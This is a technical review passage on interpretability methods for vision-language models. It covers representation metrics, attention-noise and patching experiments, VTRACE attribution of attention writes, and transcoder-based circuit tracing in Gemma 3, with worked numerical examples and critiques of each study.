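Effective rank counts directions, weighting weak ones less. Singular values of 2 and 2 give an effective rank of 2, values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, and values of 3 and 0 give 1.

The span of a set of vectors is everything one can build by scaling and adding them. The vectors (2,0,0) and (0,1,0) span the plane of the first two coordinates, which contains (1,1,0) but not (0,0,1). If X′ is the matrix after an update, the Representation Information Discrepancy (RID) is

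RID = |eRank(X′) − eRank(X)| / min(S, H) + (‖R‖ + ‖C‖) / (2‖X′‖)

where R is the part of X′ outside the span of X's rows, C is the part outside the span of its columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. R holds new directions in the residual stream, and C holds new patterns across tokens. RID runs from 0 to 2.

The second metric, Mixing Information Gain (MixIG), is meant to capture redistribution within the existing directions. For each token, Xi and colleagues compute the cosine similarity to every token, rescale the similarities to between 0 and 1, and divide them by their total so they sum to 1. They then take the entropy of these values and average it over tokens. MixIG is the change in that average after an update, so it is positive when the update makes the tokens more evenly similar to one another.

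### Attention rearranges and MLPs add

Xi and colleagues applied both metrics to 15 open models from the Qwen, LLaVA and related families. They also ran two controls, one that used random matrices inside attention and one that replaced attention's update with random vectors.

| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Attention with random matrices | 0.44 | −0.50 |
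| Random vectors instead of attention's update | 0.61 | −0.80 |

Switching the model's positional encoding on or off changes RID by 0.062, so attention adds hardly any new directions by this measure. The random vectors had the same mean and variance as attention's real updates, which rules out those updates being too small to register. Attention could have produced a high RID, because a head's matrix W could send what it copies in any direction, and random matrices did produce a high RID. Xi and colleagues conclude that attention reconfigures information that is already present, while MLPs expand the set of directions in use. This difference between attention and MLPs held across all 15 models.

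The MixIG values are harder to interpret. With the formula as written, the average entropy can vary by at most one bit, however long the sequence is. Because each layer starts from the previous layer's output, the total gain across layers can't exceed one bit either. An average gain of 0.61 per layer is therefore impossible, and the figure is presumably a total across layers or a rescaled value.

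MixIG also measures similarity, which is only indirectly related to information flow. An MLP that added the same large vector at every position would make the tokens more alike and raise MixIG without moving any information between them.

### An exchange that the joint span hides

In the three-dimensional example, the image position holds (2,0,0) and the text position holds (0,1,0). Leaving out the filler, these two rows span the plane of the first two coordinates. Attention copies (1,0,0) to the text position, which becomes (1,1,0). A researcher would want to detect this transfer from image to text, but (1,1,0) lies in the plane the two rows already spanned, so the transfer affects RID only through a slight change in effective rank.

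The MLP then adds (0,0,1) at both positions, since its unit also fires on the strong dog signal at the image position. This direction is new to both. Computing RID over both positions, and then over the text position alone, gives quite different pictures:

| Positions in X | Attention's RID | MLP's RID |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The first row resembles the averages from the real models. In the second row, attention adds more novelty than the MLP. Attention can therefore have a low RID even when it transfers a lot of information from image to text and is the main source of new content at text positions. The metric could detect this transfer only if Xi and colleagues computed it separately for each modality.

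*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) does separate the two by tracking, across 32 layers, how much of each image token lies outside the subspace that the text tokens occupy. This residual shrinks with depth for most image tokens but stays high for a small subset, even in deep layers. The paper describes the shrinkage as the model transforming visual representations until they align with text.

The example suggests that image tokens can also appear to become text when the text takes on image directions and the text subspace is recomputed at each layer. Before attention acts, the image vector (2,0,0) is orthogonal to the text vector (0,1,0). Attention changes the text vector to (1,1,0), and half of the image vector's squared length then lies along it, although the image vector hasn't changed.

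*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) provides some support for that reading. It reports a measure closely related to effective rank, computed separately for image and text tokens, in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The measure settled for image tokens after a brief adjustment in the early layers, but kept fluctuating for text tokens throughout the network. This fits the finding of Krojer and colleagues that image tokens change little from layer to layer, though two sets of vectors can have the same effective rank and point in different directions.

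### Replacing attention weights with noise

Xi and colleagues also tested whether models need the attention weights they compute. In selected heads and layers, they replaced the attention scores with Gaussian noise, attention maps from the image encoder, or a simple measure of how much detail each patch contains. The table gives accuracy on five of the seven benchmarks. POPE contains questions about whether an object is present, RealWorldQA uses everyday photographs, MMMU covers academic subjects, VMC-Bench combines questions from 20 datasets, and MathVista tests visual mathematics.

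| Model | Layers with noise | POPE | RealWorldQA | MMMU | VMC-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.54 | 65.75 | 51.77 | 74.34 | 63.3 |
| | 1–27 | 87.51 | 66.54 | 51.76 | 74.76 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 74.38 | 47.71 | 34.12 | 48.71 | 21.9 |
| | 18–23 | 75.02 | 47.58 | 35.23 | 50.70 | 22.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 86.21 | 56.73 | 41.51 | 66.79 | 63.7 |
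| | 21–27 | 87.28 | 59.09 | 40.99 | 67.80 | 64.3 |

Across all 28 comparisons, including those with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other two benchmarks, noise lowered the score in only 4, by at most 0.52 points. Xi and colleagues take this as evidence of substantial redundancy in visual attention.

This is consistent with the knockout studies, in which blocking attention to the image often ruined the answer, because a random weight still lets some image information through, while a block removes all of it. Suppose that in the small example, noise changes the weights on the image and the filler from 0.5 each to 0.3 and 0.7. The head still copies 0.3 × (2,0,0) = (0.6,0,0), the MLP unit computes ReLU(0.6 + 1 − 1) = 0.6, and the model still leans towards "dog". If the edge is blocked, the head copies nothing from the image and the MLP unit outputs zero.

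With many tokens, random scores give every position about the same weight on average. If 576 of 650 tokens belong to the image, the image receives nearly 90% of the attention. That may well be more than the trained model would give it, but the noise destroys the selection of particular patches.

The noise may also have left the route from image to text unchanged. The encoder's attention maps have entries only for pairs of patches. If the noise version likewise replaces only the scores between patches, text positions keep their learned weights on the image, and the test provides no evidence about the exchange between modalities.

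The choice of heads and layers also matters a great deal. Xi and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they give to tokens outside the image and replaced only a middle band of that ranking, which was 30% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision and 60% in LLaVA-1.5. The Qwen result therefore covers nearly every layer but leaves 70% of the heads in each layer intact. In layers 21 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision, replacing all heads cut the VMC-Bench score from 66.8 to 30.1, while replacing only the 30% that attend most to text cut it to 47.3.

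In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the layers with noise come after most of the transfer that knockouts found. Moving the same six-layer window earlier gives these VMC-Bench scores, against 48.7 for the intact model:

| Layers with noise | Score |
|---|---|
| 2–7 | 36.3 |
| 6–11 | 40.3 |
| 12–17 | 46.9 |
| 18–23 | 50.7 |
| 24–29 | 49.0 |

The model therefore tolerates noise best where knockouts also found little left to transfer, and the two methods largely agree.

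Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by comparing scores on VMC-Bench, which is one of the benchmarks in the results and includes questions from three of the others. This probably explains some of the apparent improvement. Several Qwen-based models trained for reasoning did much worse. With noise in all heads of layers 1 to 27, three of them scored between 9% and 15%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

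A smaller analysis supports the claim that models misdirect their visual attention. Xi and colleagues linked two patches whenever the attention weight from one to the other was at least 0.1. Links involving the object in the question made up 13.1% of all links in 100 correctly answered cases and 4.2% in 100 wrong ones. This difference could reflect object size as much as misdirected attention, because a small object covers fewer patches, so it would have fewer links and also be harder to see.

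### Update sizes in PaliGemma

Shanbhag and colleagues ignore direction and measure size. Their main model is PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and turns each picture into 1,024 image tokens. For each layer they compute

update(l) = average of ‖h(l) − h(l−1)‖

separately over image tokens and text tokens. Both averages are high at layer 0 and low through layer 6. At layer 7 the text tokens suddenly receive a large update while the image tokens do not. The two then rise together through layer 14 and climb steeply in layers 15 to 17.

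Shanbhag and colleagues interpret the layer-7 spike as a bottleneck in which the model processes text while image processing pauses. Their breakdown by component shows that the spike comes from the MLP, whose average update at text positions jumps to a norm of about 100. This makes the spike less relevant to cross-modal exchange, because an MLP reads only the position it writes to. The norm can't distinguish between an MLP transforming image content that attention brought over earlier and one working on text alone.

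An average can also hide an uneven distribution. If one of ten text tokens receives an update of length 1,000 and the others almost none, the average is still about 100. Attention sinks often have unusually large vectors, so a spike in the average may come from a single token that carries no content. Because the states can grow with depth, an update of length 100 may also change the state much more in an early layer than in a later one.

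The spike occurs at different layers in other models, such as layer 1 in Qwen2-VL-2B. In the 42-layer PaliGemma2-10B, text tokens receive updates of about 200 at layer 0 and continue to receive larger updates than image tokens until around layer 25, but image tokens receive the larger updates in the final layer. The relative contributions of attention and MLPs also differ between models. MLPs account for over 80% of the update to image tokens in PaliGemma-3B's last layer, whereas in PaliGemma2-10B most of the MLP update to image tokens occurs in the early layers.

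### Patching early states into late layers

The study's most striking numbers come from activation patching. Shanbhag and colleagues recorded states at layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B and inserted them at layers 15 to 17 of the same run, first for the image tokens and then for the text tokens. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original output distribution P and the new one Q:

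KL = Σ P log(P / Q)

where the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. If the intact model is certain of its answer and the patched one gives that answer 82%, the divergence is 0.20. That was the mean for image tokens. For text tokens the mean was 34.23, which in the same simplified case would leave the original answer with a probability of about one in a thousand trillion.

Shanbhag and colleagues infer that image representations barely change with depth, while text needs continuous processing. The claim about images agrees with results from Ghosh and colleagues, who combined image states from one layer with text states from a later one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions kept nearly the same meaning however far apart the two layers were.

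The comparison with text is unfair, though, because the text patch covers every position after the image, including the one that produces the answer. Layers 15 to 17 are the last three in the model, so after that position is overwritten, the model must compute its answer from a state that has been through only a few layers, and the output is bound to collapse. The image patch can affect the answer only if text positions attend to the image in the remaining layers. A fairer test would leave the final position unpatched.

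Some results for PaliGemma2-10B suggest that text does not need the model's full depth. When the researchers moved text states from layers 18–22 to layers 38–41, the correct answer's logit fell only from 12.84 to 12.63, while the equivalent image patch raised it by 3.59. If the text states at layer 22 still needed information from the image, removing the later text processing should have lowered the logit more, unless the model could guess the answer without the image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, by contrast, moving text states from any source layer tested lowered the logit by more than 13.

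### Late integration or early transfer?

Shanbhag and colleagues describe a workflow in which the model processes the text first and retrieves the image near the end. Their patching result is also consistent with the opposite account. If text positions had already received all the relevant image information by layer 14, changing the image tokens at layers 15 to 17 would also have little effect.

One of Shanbhag and colleagues' own results fits early transfer better. Inserting the early image states into the middle layers produced a mean divergence of 0.89, more than four times that from inserting them into the late layers. They suggest that the image representations regain their stability at the end. But text positions may simply read the image mostly in the middle layers, where a slightly wrong image state does the most harm.

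Their attention measurements are weak evidence for late retrieval. Attention to the average image token stays below 0.001 until it peaks at 0.0013 in layer 16, while the average text token receives about 0.005. But with 1,024 image tokens, an average of 0.0005 adds up to about half of all attention. The peak would add up to more than 100%, so the scale of the measurement is unclear. For Qwen2-VL, they treat the absence of attention from image tokens to text as a sign of poor integration, but a causal mask prevents such attention whenever the image comes first.

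Removing the image tokens is a more direct test. Fan and colleagues discarded them from layer 26 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA went from 61.95 to 61.91. Ghosh and colleagues varied the cut-off layer and found that single-token answers survived fairly early removal, while captions needed the image tokens until late in the network. A model writing a caption has to draw on the image again for each new detail, so its use of the image in late layers doesn't show that it first integrated the image there.

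Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran the kind of patching that can separate the two accounts. Instead of moving states between layers, they inserted states from a run on a different picture with the same question. If the model still reads the image tokens after a given layer, replacing them there should change the answer. If the text already holds the content, only replacing the text tokens should. Their score is

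restoration = (P(patched) − P(original)) / (P(other) − P(original))

where each P is the probability of the other picture's answer, in the patched run, the original run and the run on the other picture. A score of 1 means that the patch transfers the answer completely.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the result depended on the task. For spatial relations, the image tokens stopped mattering after the intermediate layers and the text tokens took over. For naming an object, patching the image tokens worked through most of the network and patching the text tokens did nothing, so the final position reads the image directly in later layers. The researchers also replaced the text tokens in every layer at once, leaving the image tokens and the final position to run normally, and counted which picture the answer followed:

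| Task | Pictures | Follows the text tokens | Follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Locating an object | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Even the prompt can change the route. When it listed the possible answers, text tokens began to carry the object's identity.

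Late reading therefore occurs in some tasks, but it isn't a general property of models that attach an encoder to a language model. Knockouts can miss it. Blocking the final position's attention to the image hardly affected object naming, because the text tokens also held enough visual information to serve as a fallback. Salazar and colleagues tested neither PaliGemma nor counting, the task in *Process then Retrieve*, so their results don't show what happens with that model or task. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) classifies PaliGemma the opposite way, as an early-fusion model, and lists LLaVA as a late-fusion one.

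### Why the model might defer the image

Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the supposed delay to semantic density. An encoder has already processed the image tokens, while word embeddings carry little context, so the early layers would have to work on the text first. To test this, they replaced eight image tokens per picture with the embeddings of similar caption words. Attention to those positions rose in early, middle and late layers.

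They interpret the rise as the model giving immature tokens more attention. But the replacement changes more than density. The language model was originally trained on word embeddings, and its heads may attend to them more readily for that reason alone. Replacing image tokens with text states from a later layer, which are dense but still textual, would help separate the two explanations.

They also removed the attention heads that attend most to the image and asked another model, Gemma-3-12B, whether the outputs were accurate.

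| Heads removed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Removing more attention heads made captions worse, but removing 20 did not make answers to questions any worse. Most of the experiments used 100 to 200 samples, and with 100 samples a score near 70% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Only the drop in caption scores with 20 heads removed is clearly larger than that. Shanbhag and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so even this drop may come from removing any 20 heads rather than from cutting off access to the image.

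## Tracing what attention writes from one token to another

An attention update is a sum over source tokens, so anyone who has the model's weights can split it into one vector per source. These vectors show which tokens supplied the update, which its size alone does not. A single run of the model gives a value for every pair of tokens, including every pairing of an image patch with a word.

### The write from source to receiver

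The matrix W that sets what an attention head copies is the product of an output matrix O and a value matrix V. If xᵢ is the normalised state of source token i, the vector that head h can copy from it is

fᵢʰ = Oʰ Vʰ xᵢ

The attention weight Aⱼᵢʰ scales this vector for receiver j. Summing over heads gives what token i writes to token j in that layer, and summing over sources gives the whole update Δⱼ:

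write(i→j) = Σₕ Aⱼᵢʰ fᵢʰ

Δⱼ = Σᵢ write(i→j)

The split is exact, but it treats the attention weights as fixed. It therefore gives little credit to a token that changes where others attend but writes little itself.

A head that gives weight 0.9 to a source whose f has length 0.1 writes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a source whose f has length 5 gives one of length 0.5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found high weights on sources with short f vectors in BERT, a text-only model. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator tokens between passages, but their f vectors tend to be shortest where the weights are highest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so heads write little from them.

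The same holds for attention sinks among image tokens. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that these patches, mostly in the background, write much less than other patches. Hiding them from the text barely changed performance, while hiding the same number of random patches lowered it significantly.

Other heavily attended patches do carry content. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced some of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B to the few unusually large vectors that the image encoder produces, which hold a coarse summary of the scene. With only these tokens as visual input, the model did well on questions about a simple picture as a whole, but removing them helped with questions about local detail. A high attention weight alone does not show whether a patch carries content.

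### Turning a vector into a score

The length of a write doesn't reflect its direction, so comparing lengths can't show when writes cancel. Suppose three sources write (3,0), (−2,0) and (0,1), so the update is (1,1). The first two writes are the longest, but they mostly cancel each other. One alternative is to project each write onto the update by taking the dot product of the two and dividing by the update's length. This gives 2.12, −1.41 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41, the length of the update.

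*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead gives a write more credit the closer it is to the total, and none if it is too far away. For the same three vectors, this rule gives all the credit to (0,1), so a write's score depends on the choice of rule as well as on what the model computes.

A high score under either rule, like a successful probe, does not show that the model uses what a token wrote. For example, an image patch that writes (5,0) scores 25 times as high by projection as one that writes (0,1), even if later layers read only the second coordinate.

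### VTRACE and the modality mean

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, built a method called VTRACE on the projection. It ranks image patches and prompt words by how much a model relied on them for a written response. The direct score from token i to token j is

W(i→j) = average over layers of max(0, Σₕ Aⱼᵢʰ ⟨fᵢʰ − mean, Δⱼ⟩) / ‖Δⱼ‖

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product and "mean" is the average of fʰ over all input tokens of the same modality. (W is now a table of scores, not the weight matrix of the earlier attention equation.)

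Without the subtraction, a component shared by all words can push them above the patches. If that component aligns with the updates at the words the model generates, even a comma scores well. Patches share a different component, which may align less. The table gives invented scores for four sources with equal attention weights:

| Source | Projection | Modality mean | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
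| Relevant word | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Comma | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Patch showing a dog | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch of grass | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The dog patch moves from third place to first because it stands out more from the other patches than the relevant word does from the other words.

Several studies suggest that such shared components exist. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) reports that tokens entering the language model have an average cosine similarity of 0.21 within a modality and 0.02 across modalities. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that image and text states occupy separate narrow cones in the middle layers. The separation varies with depth, though. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports that image and text regions mix steadily in LLaVA, while in Qwen3-VL they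 mix early, partly separate and mix again. All three studies measured states rather than writes, so they don't show that the shared part of a write favours words.

The model may also use the shared part. Hua and colleagues gave models an image with a caption about something else and asked what was in one or the other. When they removed the markers that label the image and the caption, three models still answered from the right source more often than not, and swapping the markers did not reverse which source they used. The models could apparently identify image content by its general character, which a modality mean would capture.

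Subtracting the average can also remove visual content. If every patch of a picture is blue and the question is about its colour, each patch writes much the same thing, so almost nothing is left after the subtraction.

VTRACE subtracts the mean only from input tokens, so generated tokens keep their shared component. This may inflate the scores of paths that run through the model's own reasoning.

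Setting negative values to zero discards evidence against an answer. Because this is done separately in each layer, a token with equal and opposite effects in layers 10 and 12 still receives a positive attribution. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a later method for reasoning language models, computes signed attributions instead.

### Adding up the paths

An image token can affect the answer through other tokens. Suppose the direct scores are 0.6 from image to question, 0.5 from question to answer and 0.1 from image to answer. The indirect path is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the total from image to answer is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. As a table, with sources in rows and receivers in columns, W is

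| | Image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying W by itself gives the paths with two edges. The only non-zero entry of W² is the 0.3 from image to answer. W³ is zero because a path with three edges would need four tokens, and there are only three.

In general, W is strictly triangular, with zeros on and below the diagonal, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. With T tokens, Wᵀ (W multiplied by itself T times) is therefore zero, and the sum over all paths is finite:

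R = W + W² + … + Wᵀ⁻¹ = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. We can check this for three tokens by multiplying (I − W) by (I + W + W²). The middle terms cancel, leaving I − W³ = I. One matrix inversion thus replaces a list of paths far too long to write out.

VTRACE first divides W by its largest entry, which changes the paths' relative weights as well as their scale. In the example, the scores become 1, 0.83 and 0.17, and the total from image to answer becomes 0.17 + 0.83 = 1. The direct path's share falls from 25% to 17% because its one edge is divided once, while the two-edge path is divided twice. The strongest edge anywhere in the sequence therefore sets how much long paths count relative to short ones for every token.

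The totals are not proportions either. If every edge in a sequence of 1,002 tokens had a score of 0.01, the path total from the first token to the last would be about 210. Early tokens also get higher totals just because they have more possible paths to the answer. VTRACE offsets this with its final score for a token:

score = (1 + total arriving from earlier tokens) × (total reaching the answer)

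The image token's score is (1 + 0) × 0.4 = 0.4, and the question token's score is (1 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.8. If all edges were equal, every token would get the same score regardless of its position.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a picture in which an officer's cap matters for the answer. The cap's patch ranks 164th of 176 by direct score, 51st when they follow only the strongest path, and 2nd when they add up all paths.

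But multiplying scores along a path leaves out what the MLP does between one attention step and the next. A question token may receive the dog signal from the image and then pass something unrelated to the answer token, and the product will still be positive. A weak image signal can also push an MLP unit over its threshold, and the unit may then add a large vector that isn't attributed to the image in the product. Ferrando and Voita give the MLP its own edge, which measures how much the MLP contributed but not which of its inputs caused the contribution.

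Averaging over layers also creates impossible paths. If the image writes to a question token in layer 30 and the answer token reads from that question token only in layer 5, no image content can travel along the path, but VTRACE still multiplies the two scores.

### Putting patches and words on one scale

Before ranking patches and words together, VTRACE adjusts the total score of the image. It measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when padding replaces the image, the prompt text or both. If the falls are 2, 3 and 6, the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect, gives the image

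½ × (2 + 6 − 3) = 2.5

and the text 3.5. VTRACE then multiplies all patch scores by one number so that the image holds 2.5/6, or 42%, of the total. The order within each modality stays the same.

### How well the rankings predict the response

Yuan and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. The model wrote one response per question, and every method ranked the input tokens for that response.

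The deletion test degrades the input in up to 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked tokens, by blurring patches and replacing words with padding. The insertion test starts from a fully degraded input and restores tokens in the same order. After each step, both tests measure the average probability of the words in the original response, rescaled so that the degraded input scores 0 and the intact one scores 1. The result of each test is the area under the curve of these values across the steps. A good ranking gives a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion.

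These averages over the six benchmarks come from the published scores:

| Method | Basis | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replacing tokens | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | Gradients | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through attention weights | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
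| Information Flow Routes | Closeness of writes to the total | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention Rollout | Products of attention weights | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance passed backwards | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | A limited number of reasoning steps | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | All paths | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE was best on every benchmark here. On Qwen3-VL-4B and two InternVL3.5 models, each tested on three benchmarks, it was best in 33 of 36 comparisons. It also led when the model's answer was wrong, a case many knockout studies leave out. None of the baselines is a random ranking, so it is hard to judge how good 0.614 is in absolute terms.

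Removing one part of VTRACE at a time shows where the lead comes from:

| Version | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the mean | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling the image | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

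The path sum matters most by far. Without it, the insertion score for image and text together is lower than that of Information Flow Routes on any of the six benchmarks. Adding path sums also improved Information Flow Routes.

Subtracting the mean has little effect, which suggests that the bias it corrects is modest or that the rescaling already corrects much of it. The rescaling has an unfair advantage because it uses the probability of the same response that the tests measure, but the table shows that VTRACE gains little from it.

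The tests keep the generated text fixed. If the response already mentions two dogs, the model can get the number from that text, and blurring the dogs may hardly affect the final answer. The measured probability covers the whole response, so much of the effect may come from the words describing the picture. Blurring one patch also changes other image tokens, since the encoder mixes information between patches.

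The tests also don't check the paths. They all change input tokens, and a ranking of inputs can be right when the paths behind it are wrong. Testing a path would require blocking one of its edges and checking whether the response changes as the score predicts. As Yuan and colleagues add longer paths, the image's share of the answer's credit rises from 0.7% for direct edges to 1.6% for paths of up to two edges and 8.5% for all paths. This fits the knockout studies in which image information reached the last position through other text. But image tokens come early in the sequence, so their share would probably rise even if the intermediate words carried no image information.

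## Circuit tracing with transcoders in Gemma 3

Circuit tracing includes the MLPs, which scores for attention writes leave out. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, whose features have explicit input and output directions, and draws the connections between features as a graph. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) developed the idea for text-only models, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) turned it into the attribution graphs that most later work uses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open chat model from Google that accepts images.

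### Training the transcoders

Gemma's image encoder computes 4,096 patch vectors for each picture and pools them into 256 image tokens. The decoder has 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions. For the MLP in each layer, Yang and colleagues train a transcoder that keeps only the 48 strongest features:

ŷ = W₂ · TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

where x is the MLP's input and ŷ the predicted output. Each feature has an encoder, the row of W₁ that it uses to detect its input, and a decoder, the column of W₂ that it writes.

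Each layer has 163,840 features, or 64 per dimension of the stream, and a token activates at most about 1 in 3,400 of them. The training set contains 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned pictures and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. One pass through it took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The passages contain about 295 million tokens and the pictures about 55 million, so image tokens make up less than a sixth of the data.

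Transcoders trained on this mixture left a smaller fraction of variance unexplained than transcoders trained on text alone. The gap was largest in the middle layers, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model integrates visual information there. But they scored each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, so the gap may only mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct. Scoring both sets on the same inputs would be a fairer comparison.

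Early layers had many dead features, which almost never fired. Yang and colleagues suspect that these layers represent colours, textures and other fine patterns that the transcoders fail to separate. The graphs are therefore least reliable where the image enters the decoder.

### Correcting the replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by its transcoder. Small errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, so errors accumulate across layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for an 18-layer text model. After they excluded the easiest prompts, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the remaining prompts.

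To study one prompt exactly, researchers add back what each transcoder missed:

e = MLP(x) − ŷ

If the MLP writes (0,0,1) and the transcoder predicts (0,0,0.9), the error is (0,0,0.1). The graph represents this error as a node that can influence later features but has no incoming edges to show what caused it. Adding the errors back makes the model reproduce the original output on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoders compute their outputs the same way the MLPs do.

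### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one picture and one prompt. Building it takes five steps:

1. Run the model and record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation factors.
2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at these values. Each head then copies a fixed proportion of each source vector, so everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear.
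3. Compute an edge from every source to every later feature and to the most likely output tokens.
4. Add up the edges into each feature, which together with its bias give its input before the ReLU.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = decₛ · J · encₜ

where aₛ is the strength of the source and w is the virtual weight. The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how a change in the stream at the source's position and layer alters the stream at the target's. It adds up every route between them through attention heads and residual connections. Image tokens and word embeddings also count as sources, with their own vectors in place of aₛ × decₛ.

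The MLP unit in the three-dimensional example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has encoder (1,1,0), bias −1 and decoder (0,0,1). The dog signal at the image position has strength 2 and direction (1,0,0). The frozen head passes on half of it, so the virtual weight is 0.5 × (1,0,0)·(1,1,0) = 0.5. The question signal is already at the text position and reaches the unit unchanged.

| Source | Strength | Virtual weight | Edge into the unit |
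|---|---|---|---|
| Dog signal at the image position | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Question signal at the text position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filler token | 0 | – | 0 |

The edges add up to 2 and the bias lowers this to 1, so the unit fires with strength 1. Its edge to the answer "dog" is also 1.

Unlike the updates alone, the graph distinguishes this unit from one that computes ReLU(x₁), which would have no edge from the question. But an edge measures a contribution to a feature's input, and the effect on its output can be quite different. Removing either the image or the question leaves 1 − 1 = 0 and switches the unit off, even though their equal edges seem to give each half the credit.

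To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale those entering each node to sum to 1, and add up all paths with the same matrix inversion as VTRACE. Each node here belongs to a particular layer, so the sum excludes the impossible paths that averaging over layers creates. Because the values are absolute, an edge that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it. Yang and colleagues keep enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence and enough edges to cover 98%, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. Building a graph for a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on one H100.

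Transcoders were originally appealing partly because the direct connection between two features at the same position has the same weight for every input. But an edge from an image token to a text token always passes through attention, so its weight holds only for the prompt it was computed on.

### Labelling features on image tokens

A feature that fires on an image token is harder to label than one that fires on text, because the encoder has mixed information from across the image into each token. Yang and colleagues therefore use attention rollout to compute a heat map for every image token. They select the most focused heads in the encoder's last few layers, average their attention weights within each layer, and multiply the results across layers. To label a feature, people compare the images and heat maps for its strongest activations. They also group features with similar roles by hand,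 and the edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members.

Recording the activations needed to label about 1,000 features in one graph takes 20 GPU hours, 60 times as long as computing the graph. The heat maps rely on attention weights, which can be high on patches that contribute little. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

To make labels clearer, they add 20 to 100 internet pictures related to the one they are tracing. About 30 pictures of sea otters made the features in the sea otter graph much easier to interpret. But using related pictures also risks confirming what the labellers expect. A feature for wet fur would fire on most of the sea otter pictures and might be labelled "sea otter". Pictures of other wet animals could expose this mistake.

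While studying written addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that features are easy to mislabel. They had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but in this setting they could plot its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the plot showed that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

### What the graphs suggest

Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic content appear only from about layer 20, while earlier features are mostly specific to one modality. They base this on labels they gave to selected features, and they don't give a count for each layer. In their addition graph, image tokens activate a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 in the lower layers, which appears to be an exception.

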